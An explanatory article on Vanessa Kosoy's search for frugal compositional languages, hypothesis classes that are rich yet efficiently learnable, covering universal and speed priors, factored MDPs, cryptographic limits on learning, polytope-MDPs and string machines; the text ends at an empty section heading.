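# Frugal compositional languages: the search for hypothesis classes that are rich and efficiently learnable

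## Before 2023: rich priors that cannot be computed and small models that can be learned

A frugal compositional language is a formal language for describing environments, whose expressions build large models out of small parts so that a short text can describe a complicated world. An agent must also be able to plan with these models, and learn which of them is true, using a feasible amount of time and data. Vanessa Kosoy posed the search for such a language as a research problem in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), an overview of Kosoy's programme for a mathematical theory of learning agents. The programme is meant as a basis for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

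Earlier work had achieved richness and efficient learnability separately. Algorithmic information theory offered a class of models that covers everything a computer can generate, but no computer can work with it. Reinforcement learning theory, the study of agents that learn from rewards, offered efficient algorithms for models far too small to describe a furnished room.

### Hypotheses, planning and regret

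A learner starts with a set of models it considers possible, called its hypothesis class, and a prior, which gives each model a weight before the learner sees any data. Bayesian learning then multiplies each weight by the probability that the model assigned to the observations, and rescales the results. Theories of this kind usually favour simple models, following Occam's razor, and measure simplicity by description length, the number of symbols needed to write the model in a fixed language. The choice of language therefore determines which models count as simple and which ones the learner can consider.

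The standard model for an agent that acts is the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP for a factory machine might have the states *good*, *worn* and *broken*, the actions *run* and *service*, a table with the probability of each next state, and a reward for every hour of output. The next state depends only on the present state and action. Planning means using a known table to compute a good policy, which is a rule that picks an action in each state. Learning means finding out enough of the table from experience. It requires both samples and computing time, and the two requirements can differ enormously. An agent may have enough data to determine the true model but too little time to compute it.

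Theorists measure learning by regret, which is the reward that the best policy for the true environment would have earned over T steps minus the reward the learner earned. A regret bound limits this loss for every environment in the class. If the bound grows like √T, the average loss per step shrinks like 1/√T, and the learner ends up close to optimal. Such bounds fail when environments contain traps, which are irreversible transitions. Kosoy gives an example with two environments. In the first, action A leads permanently to a good state and action B to a bad one. In the second, the outcomes are swapped. The first move determines which state the learner stays in, so no learner does well in both environments. Regret theorems therefore assume that the agent can always recover from a mistake or that the world resets at intervals.

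### The Solomonoff prior and AIXI

Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior over all computable sources of data in 1964. Take a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and feed it random bits from coin flips. The Solomonoff prior M(x) is the probability that its output begins with the string x. A particular program p of ℓ(p) bits comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ(p)), so

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)),

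where the sum runs over the programs whose output begins with x. A program ten bits shorter than another weighs about a thousand times as much.

How well M predicts depends on the Kolmogorov complexity K(μ) of the true source μ, which is the length of the shortest program that computes μ. Hutter (2003), in *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors*, lays out the argument. Up to a constant factor, M is a mixture of all the candidate sources in which μ has weight 2^(−K(μ)). M(x) can therefore fall below μ(x) by that factor at most, however long x grows. Taking logarithms gives a fixed allowance of K(μ)·ln 2, plus a constant, for the whole infinite sequence, and every inaccurate forecast uses up part of it. For sequences of zeros and ones the result is Solomonoff's convergence theorem:

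Σₜ E[(M(0 | past) − μ(0 | past))²] ≤ ½ · ln 2 · K(μ) + O(1).

The left side sums the expected squared error of the forecast over infinitely many steps. If the laws of a world fit into 1,000 bits, this sum is at most about 347, plus a constant that depends on the choice of machine. Ignoring that constant, the typical error can reach 0.1 at no more than about 35,000 steps in total.

No program can compute M. One can run all programs in parallel and add each one's weight when it prints x, and the sum approaches M(x) from below. But some programs run forever without printing anything further, and no general procedure can distinguish them from programs that are merely slow, so one never knows how close the sum is to M(x). Hutter proves that if a program can approximate a prior's values to any desired accuracy, that prior cannot give every computable source the guaranteed share of weight that M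 gives it. The underlying argument is diagonalisation. For any computable predictor, one can write a program that always continues the sequence with the bit the predictor considers less likely, which produces a computable sequence that the predictor gets wrong at every step.

AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent, applies the Solomonoff prior to environments that respond to actions, and chooses the actions with the highest expected utility under that prior. Like the prior, AIXI is uncomputable. Kosoy treats it as the idealisation from which a theory of real agents has to start.

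### What a charge for running time buys

An obvious repair is to penalise programs for being slow as well as for being long. Jürgen Schmidhuber did so in 2002 with the speed prior. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, analysed a variant that divides each program's weight by the time t(p, x) it needs to print x:

S(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)) / t(p, x).

Under this prior, doubling a program's running time lowers its weight as much as adding one bit to its length. A predictor that uses the prior does well on any source whose probabilities a program can estimate to within a constant factor in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the data. Over n steps, its expected loss exceeds that of a predictor that uses the source's true probabilities by at most the order of √(n log n). On a deterministic sequence that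 a program can generate in polynomial time, it makes about log n mistakes.

These are strong guarantees for a class that seems to contain everything a practical learner could want, but S takes too long to evaluate. The algorithm of Filan and colleagues runs all programs in successive phases, with phase k taking about k·2^k steps, and adds up the weights it finds. The uncounted weight after k phases shrinks only like 1/k, while S(x) may be as small as 2^(−n) for a string x of n bits. So k must reach roughly 2^n, which makes the running time roughly 2^(2^n), with an exponent above a thousand for just ten bits of data.

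Better algorithms might lower that figure, but none can reduce it to polynomial time, because diagonalisation also applies here. If a polynomial-time approximation existed, a sequence built to contradict its every prediction could also be generated in polynomial time. The predictor would then make about log n mistakes on that sequence by the theorem but n mistakes by construction, which is a contradiction. Filan and colleagues observe that the same argument applies to the Solomonoff prior and both speed priors, because each predicts every sequence in some computability class and so cannot belong to that class. Schmidhuber's original speed prior takes somewhat less time to compute, exponential in general and polynomial along sequences that are themselves easy to generate. Filan and colleagues could prove good prediction for it only on deterministic sequences.

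Vladimir Vovk found a polynomial-time alternative in 1989, which Filan and colleagues discuss. Vovk fixed the time limit in advance and limited the description of the source to about log n bits by step n. Few programs are that short, so a computer can try them all. The drawbacks are an arbitrary cut-off and very little room for detail, since log n is only about thirty bits after a billion observations.

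### Small MDPs, and large ones made of parts

A tabular MDP lists its states and stores a transition probability for every combination of state, action and next state. With S states and A actions, the table has S²A entries, and the usual planning method, which works backwards from the last step, goes through all of them once for each step of the plan. More states and actions also require more data. *Near-optimal Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs* (Osband and Van Roy, 2014) starts from the known lower bound that any algorithm designed to handle all MDPs has regret of order √(SAT) over T steps on some of them. The average loss per step is then of order √(SA/T), which stays large until T exceeds SA, so roughly speaking, the agent has to try every action in every state.

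Kosoy illustrates the problem with a world of 20 objects that can each be in 10 states. The objects together have 10²⁰ possible joint states, and a computer that visited a billion of them per second would need about 3,000 years to see each one once. If the objects do not affect each other, each needs only its own 10-by-10 transition table for a given action. These tables contain 2,000 numbers in total, while a single table over joint states would contain 10⁴⁰.

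Factored MDPs extend this saving to parts that interact, provided that each part depends directly on only a few others. Part i has its own probability table Pᵢ, which refers to a small set Zᵢ of variables, and the joint probability is the product

P(s′ | s, a) = Πᵢ Pᵢ(s′ᵢ | variables in Zᵢ).

Osband and Van Roy give the example of a production line on which each machine can be influenced only by its direct neighbours within one time step. If the 20 objects form such a line and the agent chooses among ten actions that affect all of them, each object's table has 10⁴ rows, one for every combination of its own state, its two neighbours' states and the action. With ten entries per row, two million numbers describe the world.

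Osband and Van Roy prove that the shorter the description, the less data the learner needs. One of their two algorithms, posterior sampling, starts each episode by drawing a model at random from the agent's current beliefs. It computes the best policy for that model, follows it until the episode ends, and then updates the beliefs. In a symmetric case with m parts of K states each and tables of J rows, the expected regret of posterior sampling is of order τ·m·√(JKT), up to logarithmic factors, where τ is the length of an episode. For the line of 20 objects, m√(JK) is about 6,300. The corresponding figure for a learner that ignores the structure, √(SA), is about 3 × 10¹⁰.

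The theorem assumes that the agent knows from the outset which parts influence which, and that it has a planner. Computing the best policy is a single line in the algorithm, but Osband and Van Roy acknowledge that this line may take exponential time even when the factored MDP has a concise description. Even if each object directly affects only its neighbours, its influence spreads further along the line at each step and reaches the whole line within 19 steps, so the value of a situation can depend on all 20 objects jointly. Good approximate planners exist for many cases of interest, and *Polynomial Time Reinforcement Learning in Factored State MDPs with Linear Value Functions* (2021) reduces the running time by adding an assumption about the value function, the expected future reward from each state. In general, factored MDPs can be learned from few samples, but planning with them still takes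 a lot of computation.

### Short descriptions that no fast learner can find

Better planning would not be enough, because cryptography provides environments where learning is infeasible even though planning is trivial and data is plentiful. The argument rests on one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to invert. If one-way functions exist, so do pseudorandom functions. These are families of functions f_k, one for each n-bit key k, that are quick to compute with the key. Without the key, no polynomial-time algorithm can tell them from a table of coin flips. Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali showed in 1986 how to build them from a generator that stretches n random bits into 2n bits that look random. The function starts with the key as its current string and reads the n-bit input one bit at a time. At each bit, it applies the generator to the current string and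 keeps the left half if the bit is 0 or the right half if it is 1. The string left after n rounds is the output.

The construction is compositional because it chains one small circuit n times. Any language with circuits and chaining can therefore express f_k in a description little longer than the key, so a prior that follows Occam's razor will give f_k considerable weight.

Suppose a learner sees random inputs, each with one output bit of f_k. It needs only about n examples to identify k, because a wrong key gives the right bit on only about half of the inputs, so each example eliminates about half of the remaining wrong keys. A learner with unlimited time could list all 2^n keys, predict each bit by majority vote, and remove every key that erred. Each mistake would remove at least half the list, so with 256-bit keys the learner would make at most 256 mistakes.

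A polynomial-time learner cannot match this. Suppose one could predict f_k on fresh inputs noticeably better than chance. We could then train it on examples from an unknown source, either f_k or a table of truly random coin flips, and test it on new inputs. No learner can predict the coin flips better than chance, so a success rate noticeably above one half would indicate that the source is f_k. The learner would therefore give us a fast test for distinguishing f_k from coin flips, and by definition no such test exists.

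The same holds for agents. Suppose an environment shows a random input in each round and gives a reward of 1 for the correct bit. The environment has no traps, and an agent with the key plans perfectly by computing f_k. An agent without the key and with only polynomial time earns an average reward near 1/2, so its regret grows like T/2 over the rounds it has time to play. Kearns and Valiant (1994) stress in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* that results of this type hold for any representation of the hypothesis that the learner can evaluate quickly, so changing the representation does not help.

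All this depends on one-way functions, which would not exist if P equalled NP, that is, if every problem with quickly checkable solutions were also quickly solvable. At the end of November 2026, Basu and Sabin (2026) reported in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* that the question was still open and that most computer scientists expect P and NP to differ. A month earlier, OpenAI had announced that one of its AI systems had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that certain logical puzzles take exponential time to solve. OpenAI had also published a manuscript and a version for the proof checker Lean. Popular AI (2026) pointed out in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* that refuting the hypothesis would not make P equal to NP. The argument about learning needs only the weaker premise that no *polynomial*-time method breaks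 the one-way functions.

Learning can be hard even in a language weaker than circuits, such as finite automata. An automaton reads a string symbol by symbol, moves among a fixed set of states, and accepts or rejects at the end. Kearns and Valiant considered a learner that receives random examples and must succeed whatever distribution they come from. They showed that if it could learn automata of polynomial size even slightly better than by guessing, it could also break the RSA cipher and factor a family of large numbers called Blum integers.

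In their proof, the learner is an eavesdropper, Eve. RSA encrypts a message x as xᵉ mod N, with e and N public, so Eve can encrypt as many messages as she likes. Each ciphertext, paired with the last bit of its message, gives her an example of the decryption function. If she could use these examples to predict that bit for ciphertexts she had not made, even slightly better than chance, earlier results would let her recover whole messages. The examples give her enough information, since the decryption function has a short description, the recipient's secret exponent. To extend the hardness result to simple machines, Kearns and Valiant add to each example the repeated squares of the ciphertext modulo N, which Eve can compute herself. Decryption with the secret exponent then only requires multiplying the right squares together, which a very shallow circuit or a Boolean formula of polynomial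 size can do. A reduction by Leonard Pitt and Manfred Warmuth extends the hardness from formulas to automata.

*New RSA number factored* reports Eric Lu's announcement of the factors of RSA-260, an 862-bit challenge number. This gives some reason to doubt the number-theoretic assumptions, but factoring one number is far from a polynomial-time method for all sizes. The hardness of learning automata also does not depend on factoring alone. *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning* (2021) derives it from a different assumption, and for examples drawn uniformly at random, so the hardness is not limited to contrived distributions.

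Unlike Eve's counterpart in these theorems, an agent can experiment. A learner that chooses its own test strings and receives counterexamples to its wrong guesses can learn a single automaton in polynomial time. But Angluin and Kharitonov, in *When Won't Membership Queries Help?*, showed under assumptions like those of Kearns and Valiant that choosing test strings does not make learning efficient when the target is a union or intersection of finitely many automata, with no fixed limit on their number. Even a simple way of combining parts can therefore prevent efficient learning. An intersection runs several automata side by side and accepts when all of them accept. Twenty automata with ten states each amount to a single machine with up to 10²⁰ states, the same exponential growth as with Kosoy's objects.

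If one-way functions exist, a frugal language cannot give short descriptions to all small circuits and still let agents learn in time polynomial in description length. It may exclude the circuits that are hard to learn, or give them descriptions so long that brute force takes only polynomial time in that length. An agent loses little if the language omits ciphers, since no feasible agent can predict well-encrypted text anyway and may as well treat it as noise. The risk is that the language also omits useful models. A limit on size or running time alone cannot separate these models from the hard functions, which are also small and fast, so the restriction has to come from the choice of operations.

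## The 2023 statement of the problem and the first candidate languages

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* treats the search for a suitable language as part of a wider problem, which Kosoy calls the frugal universal prior. Such a prior, or more precisely a family of priors, should meet four requirements:

1. It follows Occam's razor, giving more probability to hypotheses with simpler descriptions.
2. It is rich enough to contain sophisticated models that apply to the real world.
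3. For each hypothesis, a feasible computation finds a policy that is at least approximately optimal. Kosoy suggests reading "feasible" as polynomial time in the length of the history and the description length of the hypothesis.
4. If the world has no traps, a feasible algorithm can learn with a good regret bound. The suggested reading is polynomial time in the length of the history, with a bound of a kind that the password game below helps to specify.

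Only the planning and learning requirements have formal definitions, so one has to judge a language's richness by the environments it can describe.

Traps are harmless in the planning requirement, because an agent that knows where they are can plan around them. But when the agent is unsure which hypothesis is true, traps make even approximating the best Bayesian policy NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check), with just a few deterministic hypotheses. Kosoy expects the learning requirement to be the stricter of the two, partly because anyone with a description of a world could run a good learner in a simulation of it and copy the policy the learner ends up with.

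The language is meant to exploit structure in the world, such as parts that lie far apart or processes that run at different speeds. Kosoy considers ordinary programs with a cap on their resources a poor substitute, perhaps because such caps are "extraneous to the compositional properties of the language". For example, two programs may each run just within a time limit but exceed it when combined, if one calls the other a thousand times. A cap on running time also limits only the computation needed to simulate a world, and acting well in that world can take far more. Kosoy's example is the partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which the agent has only partial information about the state. Simulating a POMDP takes polynomial time, while finding an approximately optimal policy is as hard as any problem solvable with polynomial memory.

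### The password game

It seems reasonable to expect regret to grow with the amount of information an agent has to learn. Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy proved a result of this type for bandits, problems in which the agent chooses repeatedly among the same options. Their bound grows with the square root of the prior's entropy. For environments with states, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* considers a bound of the form

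Õ(K^α · τ^β · T^δ), with δ < 1.

K is the Kolmogorov complexity of the MDP together with the rules that connect its states and actions to what the agent observes and does. The diameter τ is the longest expected time needed to get from one state to another, and T is the number of steps. The other letters are constants, and Õ hides logarithmic factors. The bound must depend on τ because a state that takes long enough to leave is effectively a trap.

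No learner can achieve this bound, and Kosoy's counterexample is a game of guessing a password. With a 30-bit password, the agent types 30 zeros and ones at a terminal. The correct password leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 per step for as long as the agent stays there, while a wrong one clears the terminal. The environment has a short description, about 30 bits plus a fixed amount for the rules. Its diameter is also small, because an agent that knows the password can reach the reward from any state within 59 steps, even if it first has to finish a mistyped attempt.

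But there are 2³⁰ possible passwords, about 1.07 billion, and each failed attempt eliminates only one. Trying them in turn takes about 540 million attempts on average, or 16 billion keystrokes. If α and β were 1 and δ were ½, the bound would allow a regret of roughly 56 million after a billion steps, ignoring the hidden factors. By then the agent has tried only about 3% of the passwords, so its expected regret is about 980 million. Other constants do not help, because each extra digit doubles the search while K and τ grow only linearly. After about 2ⁿ steps of an n-digit game, the agent's regret is of order 2ⁿ, whereas the bound allows only a power of n times 2^(δn), which is smaller once n is large.

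Unlike the pseudorandom functions discussed earlier, the password game cannot be learned even with unlimited computing power, because the data does not contain the necessary information. The game needs only sixty states, not a billion, if the environment tracks just how many digits the agent has typed and whether they were all correct. The agent must not see whether they were correct, or it could learn the password digit by digit. Alessandro Ronca and Giuseppe De Giacomo, who studied such environments under the name regular decision processes, avoid the problem by assuming that random actions are likely to reach every state. Kosoy considers that assumption a useful start but clearly not general enough.

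Kosoy's own proposal is to weaken the bound by treating patternless information differently from structure. It borrows a definition from algorithmic statistics. Consider all the ways of writing a string x as a program p plus an input y whose combined length exceeds K(x) by at most a small allowance c. The length of the shortest such p is the sophistication of x. A random string has almost none, since p can simply be "print the input". If P is the sophistication of the environment, one can hope for a bound like

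Õ(P^α · 2^(η(K + c − P)) · τ^β · T^δ),

where η is another constant. Regret may now grow exponentially with the random part of the description, but only polynomially with the structured part. In the password game, P covers the rules and K − P is about 30. With η = 1, the new factor is at least about a billion, which leaves room for brute force.

On its own, this formula gives too loose a bound when a world has random details that are easy to observe. A world with a thousand unknown but visible coin biases would have an enormous exponential factor, although an agent can estimate each bias by counting. Kosoy therefore suggests a second version that describes a whole family of MDPs and accounts for such details through a power of the family's dimension. Both versions are hoped-for theorems, and neither has been proved. The weaker bound also undermines the argument that good learning implies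 good planning. A planner given the description of a password game can read the password in it, but a learner in a simulation of the game may still need a billion attempts.

In *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, a running collection of notes, Kosoy later reconsidered programs with a time limit. A Solomonoff prior restricted to such programs is hard to use partly because exact inference would require recognising pseudorandom sequences, which no polynomial-time algorithm can do. But predicting such a sequence means finding its seed, and the seed has no pattern. A bound that permits regret exponential in the length of the seed might therefore be achievable in feasible time. Kosoy calls this a bold conjecture, and it presupposes a time-bounded theory of sophistication that does not exist yet. The evidence for it is that if one-way functions did not exist, time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity would be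 easy to compute in the average case, so pseudorandomness may be the only obstacle. Kosoy admits that a result about the average case is much weaker evidence than one about every case. If the conjecture is true, the 2023 objection to time-limited programs is much weaker where learning is concerned.

### Compositional polytope-MDPs

The most concrete language among Kosoy's 2023 starting points is compositional polytope-MDPs. It formalises two observations about ordinary planning. The first is that one can plan next month's exercise and research more or less separately. The second is that someone booking a trip to Paris has to think about flights, the airline's website and the next key to press, but not yet about the escalator at the airport.

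The construction represents behaviour by long-run frequencies. For an MDP, let q(s, a) be the share of time that the agent spends in state s taking action a. These shares are non-negative, add up to 1, and satisfy a balance condition for every state s′:

Σₐ q(s′, a) = Σₛ Σₐ q(s, a) · P(s′ | s, a).

The left side is the time spent in s′, and the right side is the rate of arrivals there. Since all these conditions are linear, the possible values of q form a polytope, a region with flat faces, such as a cube. The long-run average reward, Σ q(s, a) · r(s, a), is also linear. Finding the best behaviour is therefore a linear program, which computers can solve in polynomial time.

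An expression in the language, which Kosoy calls a term, has a list of inputs and one output. Each input has a polytope of available actions. For a choice among separate actions, this is the set of all probability distributions over them. The output has a polytope of long-run behaviours. The basic terms are finite MDPs in which every state can be reached from every other. Each state has an input attached, and its transition probabilities are an affine function of the chosen action (linear plus a constant).

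The first operation, the product, combines two terms as parts that do not interact. Only one is active at a time, and a marker in the state records which. The switching rule can be any rule that switches often enough. The behaviour polytope of the product is the product of the two terms' polytopes.

The second operation, time hierarchy, combines a slow term with one fast term for each of its inputs. While the slow term stays in one state, the fast term for that state's input runs, and an affine map turns the fast term's long-run frequencies into an action of the slow term. With high probability, the next step is a step of the fast term, but occasionally the slow state changes, with probabilities that depend on what the agent has done since the previous slow change. The map must cover every slow action, so that the fast behaviour can produce any action the slow plan may require. Kosoy lists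 the corners of each action polytope as well as its faces because this makes the condition easy to check. If every corner is the image of some fast behaviour, so is every point between the corners.

A small example is a worker with one machine. On the fast level, the worker is at either the press or the toolbox and decides each minute whether to stay or move. The fast reward is the share of time spent at the press. On the slow level, which changes about once a day, the machine is either good or worn, and a good machine earns an extra reward of 1. At each slow step, a good machine becomes worn with probability 0.1, regardless of what the worker has done. A worn machine becomes good with probability p, the share of time the worker has spent at the toolbox since the last slow step.

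Planning starts at the fast level. If the slow plan sets the toolbox share to p, the maximum reward at the fast level is 1 − p. The slow problem then has only two states and no minute-by-minute detail, with rewards of 2 − p while the machine is good and 1 − p while it is worn. The solution sets p to 0 when the machine is good and to 1 when it is worn. The machine is then good 10/11 of the time, and the average reward is about 1.82, compared with 1 for a worker who never services it. Finally, the planner returns to the fast level and finds behaviour that produces each p, which here means staying at the press when p is 0 and at the toolbox when p is 1.

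The toolbox yields no reward on the fast level. But servicing a worn machine for a full slow step adds about 1.82 to later reward and reduces output by 1, while servicing a good machine adds nothing. The slow level thus gives the fast level a goal that is worth pursuing only as a means, which is why Kosoy regards the planning method as a formalisation of instrumental goals.

Twenty such workshops joined by products have 2⁵⁹ states (almost 600 million billion). The planner never lists them, because the reward of a product is a weighted sum of the rewards of its parts and each workshop can be optimised separately. Planning therefore takes time polynomial in the length of the description, a result Kosoy states without proof. Strictly, an expression stands for a region of MDPs in which the slow changes are rare enough and the switching is frequent enough.

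The result also assumes that the best fast reward for a given slow action is an affine function of that action, as 1 − p is. This lets the slow level represent the fast one by a few numbers, but it excludes common situations. If the press had to cool down for a third of the time anyway, servicing would reduce output only when it took more than a third of the time. The graph of the best fast reward would then have a bend, so the assumption would fail.

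The product is also restrictive, because its components must be independent. Two workers who compete for one toolbox are not independent, and neither are neighbouring machines on Osband and Van Roy's production line. Either case could be described as a single basic MDP, but that would require the full table of joint states. Factored MDPs allow such interactions, but planning in them is hard. Polytope-MDPs make planning easy by allowing influence only between a slow process and the fast ones inside it.

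Weighting expressions by their length could satisfy another requirement, Occam's razor. The learning requirement is still open, and *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* calls for regret bounds, first for learners with unlimited computing power and then for efficient ones. The meaning of an expression also has to include observations, since the construction so far refers directly to states that a real agent would have to infer. Kosoy also wants further operations and a version for agents whose hypotheses only partly describe the world. In a later comment on the article, Kosoy mentioned an unpublished draft on the language by scholars in a mentoring programme, and described the search for frugal languages as "still very much open".

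### Infra-Bayesian logic

Infra-Bayesianism, another strand of Kosoy's programme, studies agents with partial hypotheses. A prior that is feasible to use will almost certainly not contain the true world, which includes other agents as complex as the learner. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can therefore leave parts of the world unspecified. The theory's basic object is the infradistribution, which in the simplest case is a convex set of probability distributions. The agent chooses the policy with the best worst case over that set.

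In ordinary logic, the meaning of a predicate is the set of things that satisfy it. Infra-Bayesian logic replaces this set with an infradistribution. "The die shows an even number" corresponds to all distributions over 2, 4 and 6. The logic can also express "this coin lands heads between 40% and 60% of the time", which does not correspond to any set of outcomes. Such statements suit reinforcement learning because the main part of an infra-Bayesian MDP is a rule that assigns each state and action an infradistribution over next states. A formula can express what the agent knows about this rule and leave the rest unspecified.

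*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* reports that the meaning of formulas in the full, higher-order logic is still partly undefined because of technical difficulties. A first-order version is fully defined but seems less natural for describing environments. Kosoy also sees hints that the propositional fragment, which has no quantifiers, may be easier to compute with than classical propositional logic, where deciding whether a formula can be true is NP-complete. Kosoy does not say what the hints are and calls the matter unclear. The logic may therefore be rich, but planning and learning with it are unexplored. String machines, the remaining starting point, build automata and MDPs from diagrams. Kosoy thinks the right answer may combine several of these languages.

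### Composition in mainstream reinforcement learning

Researchers outside Kosoy's programme also build MDPs out of parts. *Categorical Semantics of Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (Georgios Bakirtzis, Michail Savvas and Ufuk Topcu, 2025) uses category theory, the mathematics of structures and the maps between them. Its main operation, the pushout, glues two MDPs together along a part they share, and chains of pushouts describe tasks that an agent has to complete one after another. Unlike Kosoy's product, the pushout allows parts to overlap. The theory covers which combinations make sense and what structure they preserve. This helps with richness, but the theory does not supply a prior, a general guarantee of fast planning or a regret bound.

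Thomas Ringstrom and Paul Schrater (2025) come closer to meeting the planning requirement in *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes*. They drop rewards and have the agent maximise the probability of reaching a goal without violating a constraint. For each policy, they compute a table of where and when it is likely to end from each starting point. They chain two tables by summing over the places and times at which the first policy may end and the second begin. The agent can then plan over goals instead of single steps, and factoring the tables keeps large problems manageable. They argue that maximising reward conflicts with this kind of modularity. Kosoy's condition on the fast rewards suggests a similar tension, since the levels don't separate cleanly without it. Ringstrom and Schrater's theory offers neither an Occam prior nor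 a regret bound for learning an unknown world.

### Objections from readers

One reader of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* thought that living things deal with traps better than the theory suggests. Evolution has given people a fear of cliff edges, after many earlier deaths. Scientists who suspect a danger look for the cheapest and safest test of their theory. This works in worlds regular enough for a model to predict a trap in advance. Kosoy's article proposes a related approach, in which an agent starts from actions it knows to be safe and uses them to discover more. Under a rich prior such discoveries can be only approximate, and Kosoy notes that it is NP-hard even to check whether a given prior with traps is learnable.

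Another reader called safety research based on AIXI overrated compared with plans to automate alignment research. Two others asked why, and the page shows no reply. A more favourable reviewer had already asked what large numbers of automated researchers should work on, and suggested the problems in Kosoy's article.

The reader raised a technical objection to Kosoy's proposed measure of how agentic a policy is. Roughly, the measure is based on the goal that best explains the policy, and equals the length of the shortest program that pursues that goal equally well. The reader pointed out that a brute-force optimiser can be very short even if it runs for an astronomically long time, so a strongly goal-directed policy might get a low score. Kosoy agreed and called the unbounded measure a toy model. A realistic version would have to count computing time as well as length, and should ultimately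 be based on the frugal universal prior.

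## String machines and later formal work, 2023 to 2026

Kosoy sketched string machines in March 2023, a month before *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, for agents that hold beliefs about computations, such as what a long program will print. Finite automata are a natural basis for such beliefs because they often lead to hypothesis classes that agents can learn efficiently. But ordinary automata have two limitations that string machines address. They read strings, while programs have the form of trees or networks, and they may need exponentially many states even for a simple task.

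### From automata to diagrams

An ordinary automaton assigns each symbol a function from the current state to the next state. It processes the string 01 by applying the function for 0 and then the function for 1, so chaining symbols corresponds to chaining functions. Category theory has general terms for this. A category consists of objects and arrows between them, and two arrows can be chained if one ends where the other starts. A functor maps one category to another and preserves the chaining. Strings form a category with a single object, in which every string is an arrow from that object to itself. An automaton is then a functor from this category to the category of sets and functions.

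This definition also works for things other than strings. In the expression (2 + 3) × (2 + 3), the multiplication has two inputs, so its function must take two states. Programs also define a term once and use it several times, so branches of the tree share parts. Kosoy covers such cases with cartesian categories, which have arrows for copying and discarding data.

A transducer produces output as well as a final state. Ordinary transducers can only add symbols to the end of their output. Kosoy's version keeps pieces of unfinished output in variables and builds new pieces from the old ones each time it reads a symbol. It can reverse a string with a single state by adding each symbol to the front, so reading 0, 1 and 1 gives 0, then 10, then 110. The output can also be a program or a part of another machine.

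The last step is to wire transducers together in a string diagram. Each box is a transducer, and each wire carries either a state or a piece of output from one box to the next.

The machines described so far are deterministic, but hypotheses also have to express uncertainty. If a program calls the same subroutine twice, an agent that does not know the result should expect it to be the same both times. Separate coin flips for each call would make the two results independent. Kosoy therefore lets all parts of a machine read from a shared supply of random bits and keeps a record of the bits already read, so that identical subroutines get identical bits.

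### The periodic-sequence example

One of Kosoy's examples is an automaton that checks whether a string repeats with period n. For a binary string and a period of 10, the symbols at positions 0, 10, 20 and so on must all be equal, as must those at positions 1, 11, 21 and so on, which gives ten groups to check. A small automaton can check one group by tracking the position modulo 10 and whether the group's symbol is 0, 1 or not yet read. This takes at most 10 × 3 states, plus one for failure. Ten such automata, with at most 310 states in total, can check the whole string.

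By direct calculation, a single automaton needs 2,048 states. It needs 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 states to store the symbols read so far until it has read ten, another 1,024 to track which ten symbols are due next after that, and one to mark failure. No two of these states can be merged, because some continuation is acceptable from one and not from the other. With period 20, the components have at most 1,220 states in total, while the single automaton has about 2.1 million.

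There are two ways to connect the components. In a chain, each component passes the string on unchanged if its test succeeds and sends a failure mark if not. In parallel, the components all read the string separately and send their results to an AND gate.

Kosoy suspected that any regular expression for this task would also be exponentially long, and a short argument confirms it. Any regular expression can be converted into a nondeterministic automaton with about as many states as the expression has symbols. Such an automaton may have several possible next states, and it accepts a string if at least one sequence of choices ends in an accepting state. For period 10, it must accept every ten-symbol word written twice. If its accepting runs for two different words w and v were in the same state at the midpoint, it would also accept w followed by v, which does not repeat. It therefore needs a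 separate state for each of the 1,024 words.

String machines can also imitate nondeterministic automata without the exponential growth in size that can come from making them deterministic. Kosoy uses an output arrow b that has an effect when applied once and no further effect when applied again. A transducer can keep one variable for each state of the nondeterministic automaton and put b in the variables of all states the automaton could have reached. Chaining variables then works like a logical OR. String machines are therefore never much longer than regular expressions, and are sometimes exponentially shorter.

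### Machines that build machines

String diagrams are arrows in a category, so a transducer can output a diagram. Kosoy adds a box, the meta-vertex, which takes a diagram and inputs for it, then runs the diagram on those inputs. This lets a machine build another machine while running and then use it.

Without a meta-vertex, a finite-state machine cannot even check whether two separate input strings are equal. The result must not depend on whether the machine reads a symbol from one string before or after a symbol from the other, so it can only process each string separately and compare the final states. There are infinitely many strings but finitely many states, so some different strings lead to the same state and the machine cannot distinguish them.

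One level of meta-vertex is enough for this. A transducer reads the first string, say 011, and turns it into a chain of three checkers for 0, 1 and 1. Each checker tests whether its input starts with its symbol and passes on the rest. A final transducer tests whether anything is left over. The meta-vertex then feeds the second string into the chain. A similar construction simulates any automaton that reads several tapes at its own pace, by chaining one copy of a single-step transducer for each symbol on the tapes.

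With unlimited levels, string machines can simulate any Turing machine. Kosoy's argument uses a cellular automaton, a row of cells that all change according to the same local rule, because such automata can carry out any computation. The string machine compares the current row with the next one and reads off the answer if they are equal. Otherwise, it builds a machine that applies the rule and compares again.

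The description of this builder has to contain the builder itself, which Kosoy admits is cheating. Kosoy proposes giving the builder a copy of itself as input, which requires a richer kind of transducer based on closed categories, where functions can serve as data. But David Jaz Myers pointed out an error in the part of the post about these transducers. In a later edit, Kosoy acknowledges having no working construction of the category they should belong to, so the argument about Turing machines is a sketch. Kosoy thinks a change in the setting would probably repair the construction.

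A language that powerful would not be frugal anyway, since it would bring back programs that never stop. Kosoy suggests giving each diagram a level and letting it run only diagrams of lower levels, which rules out endless loops. Outputs could still become enormous, even without a meta-vertex. A transducer that doubles a variable at every symbol turns ten symbols into about a thousand, and a second such transducer turns that output into more than 10³⁰⁰ symbols.

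### Bounds on size and running time

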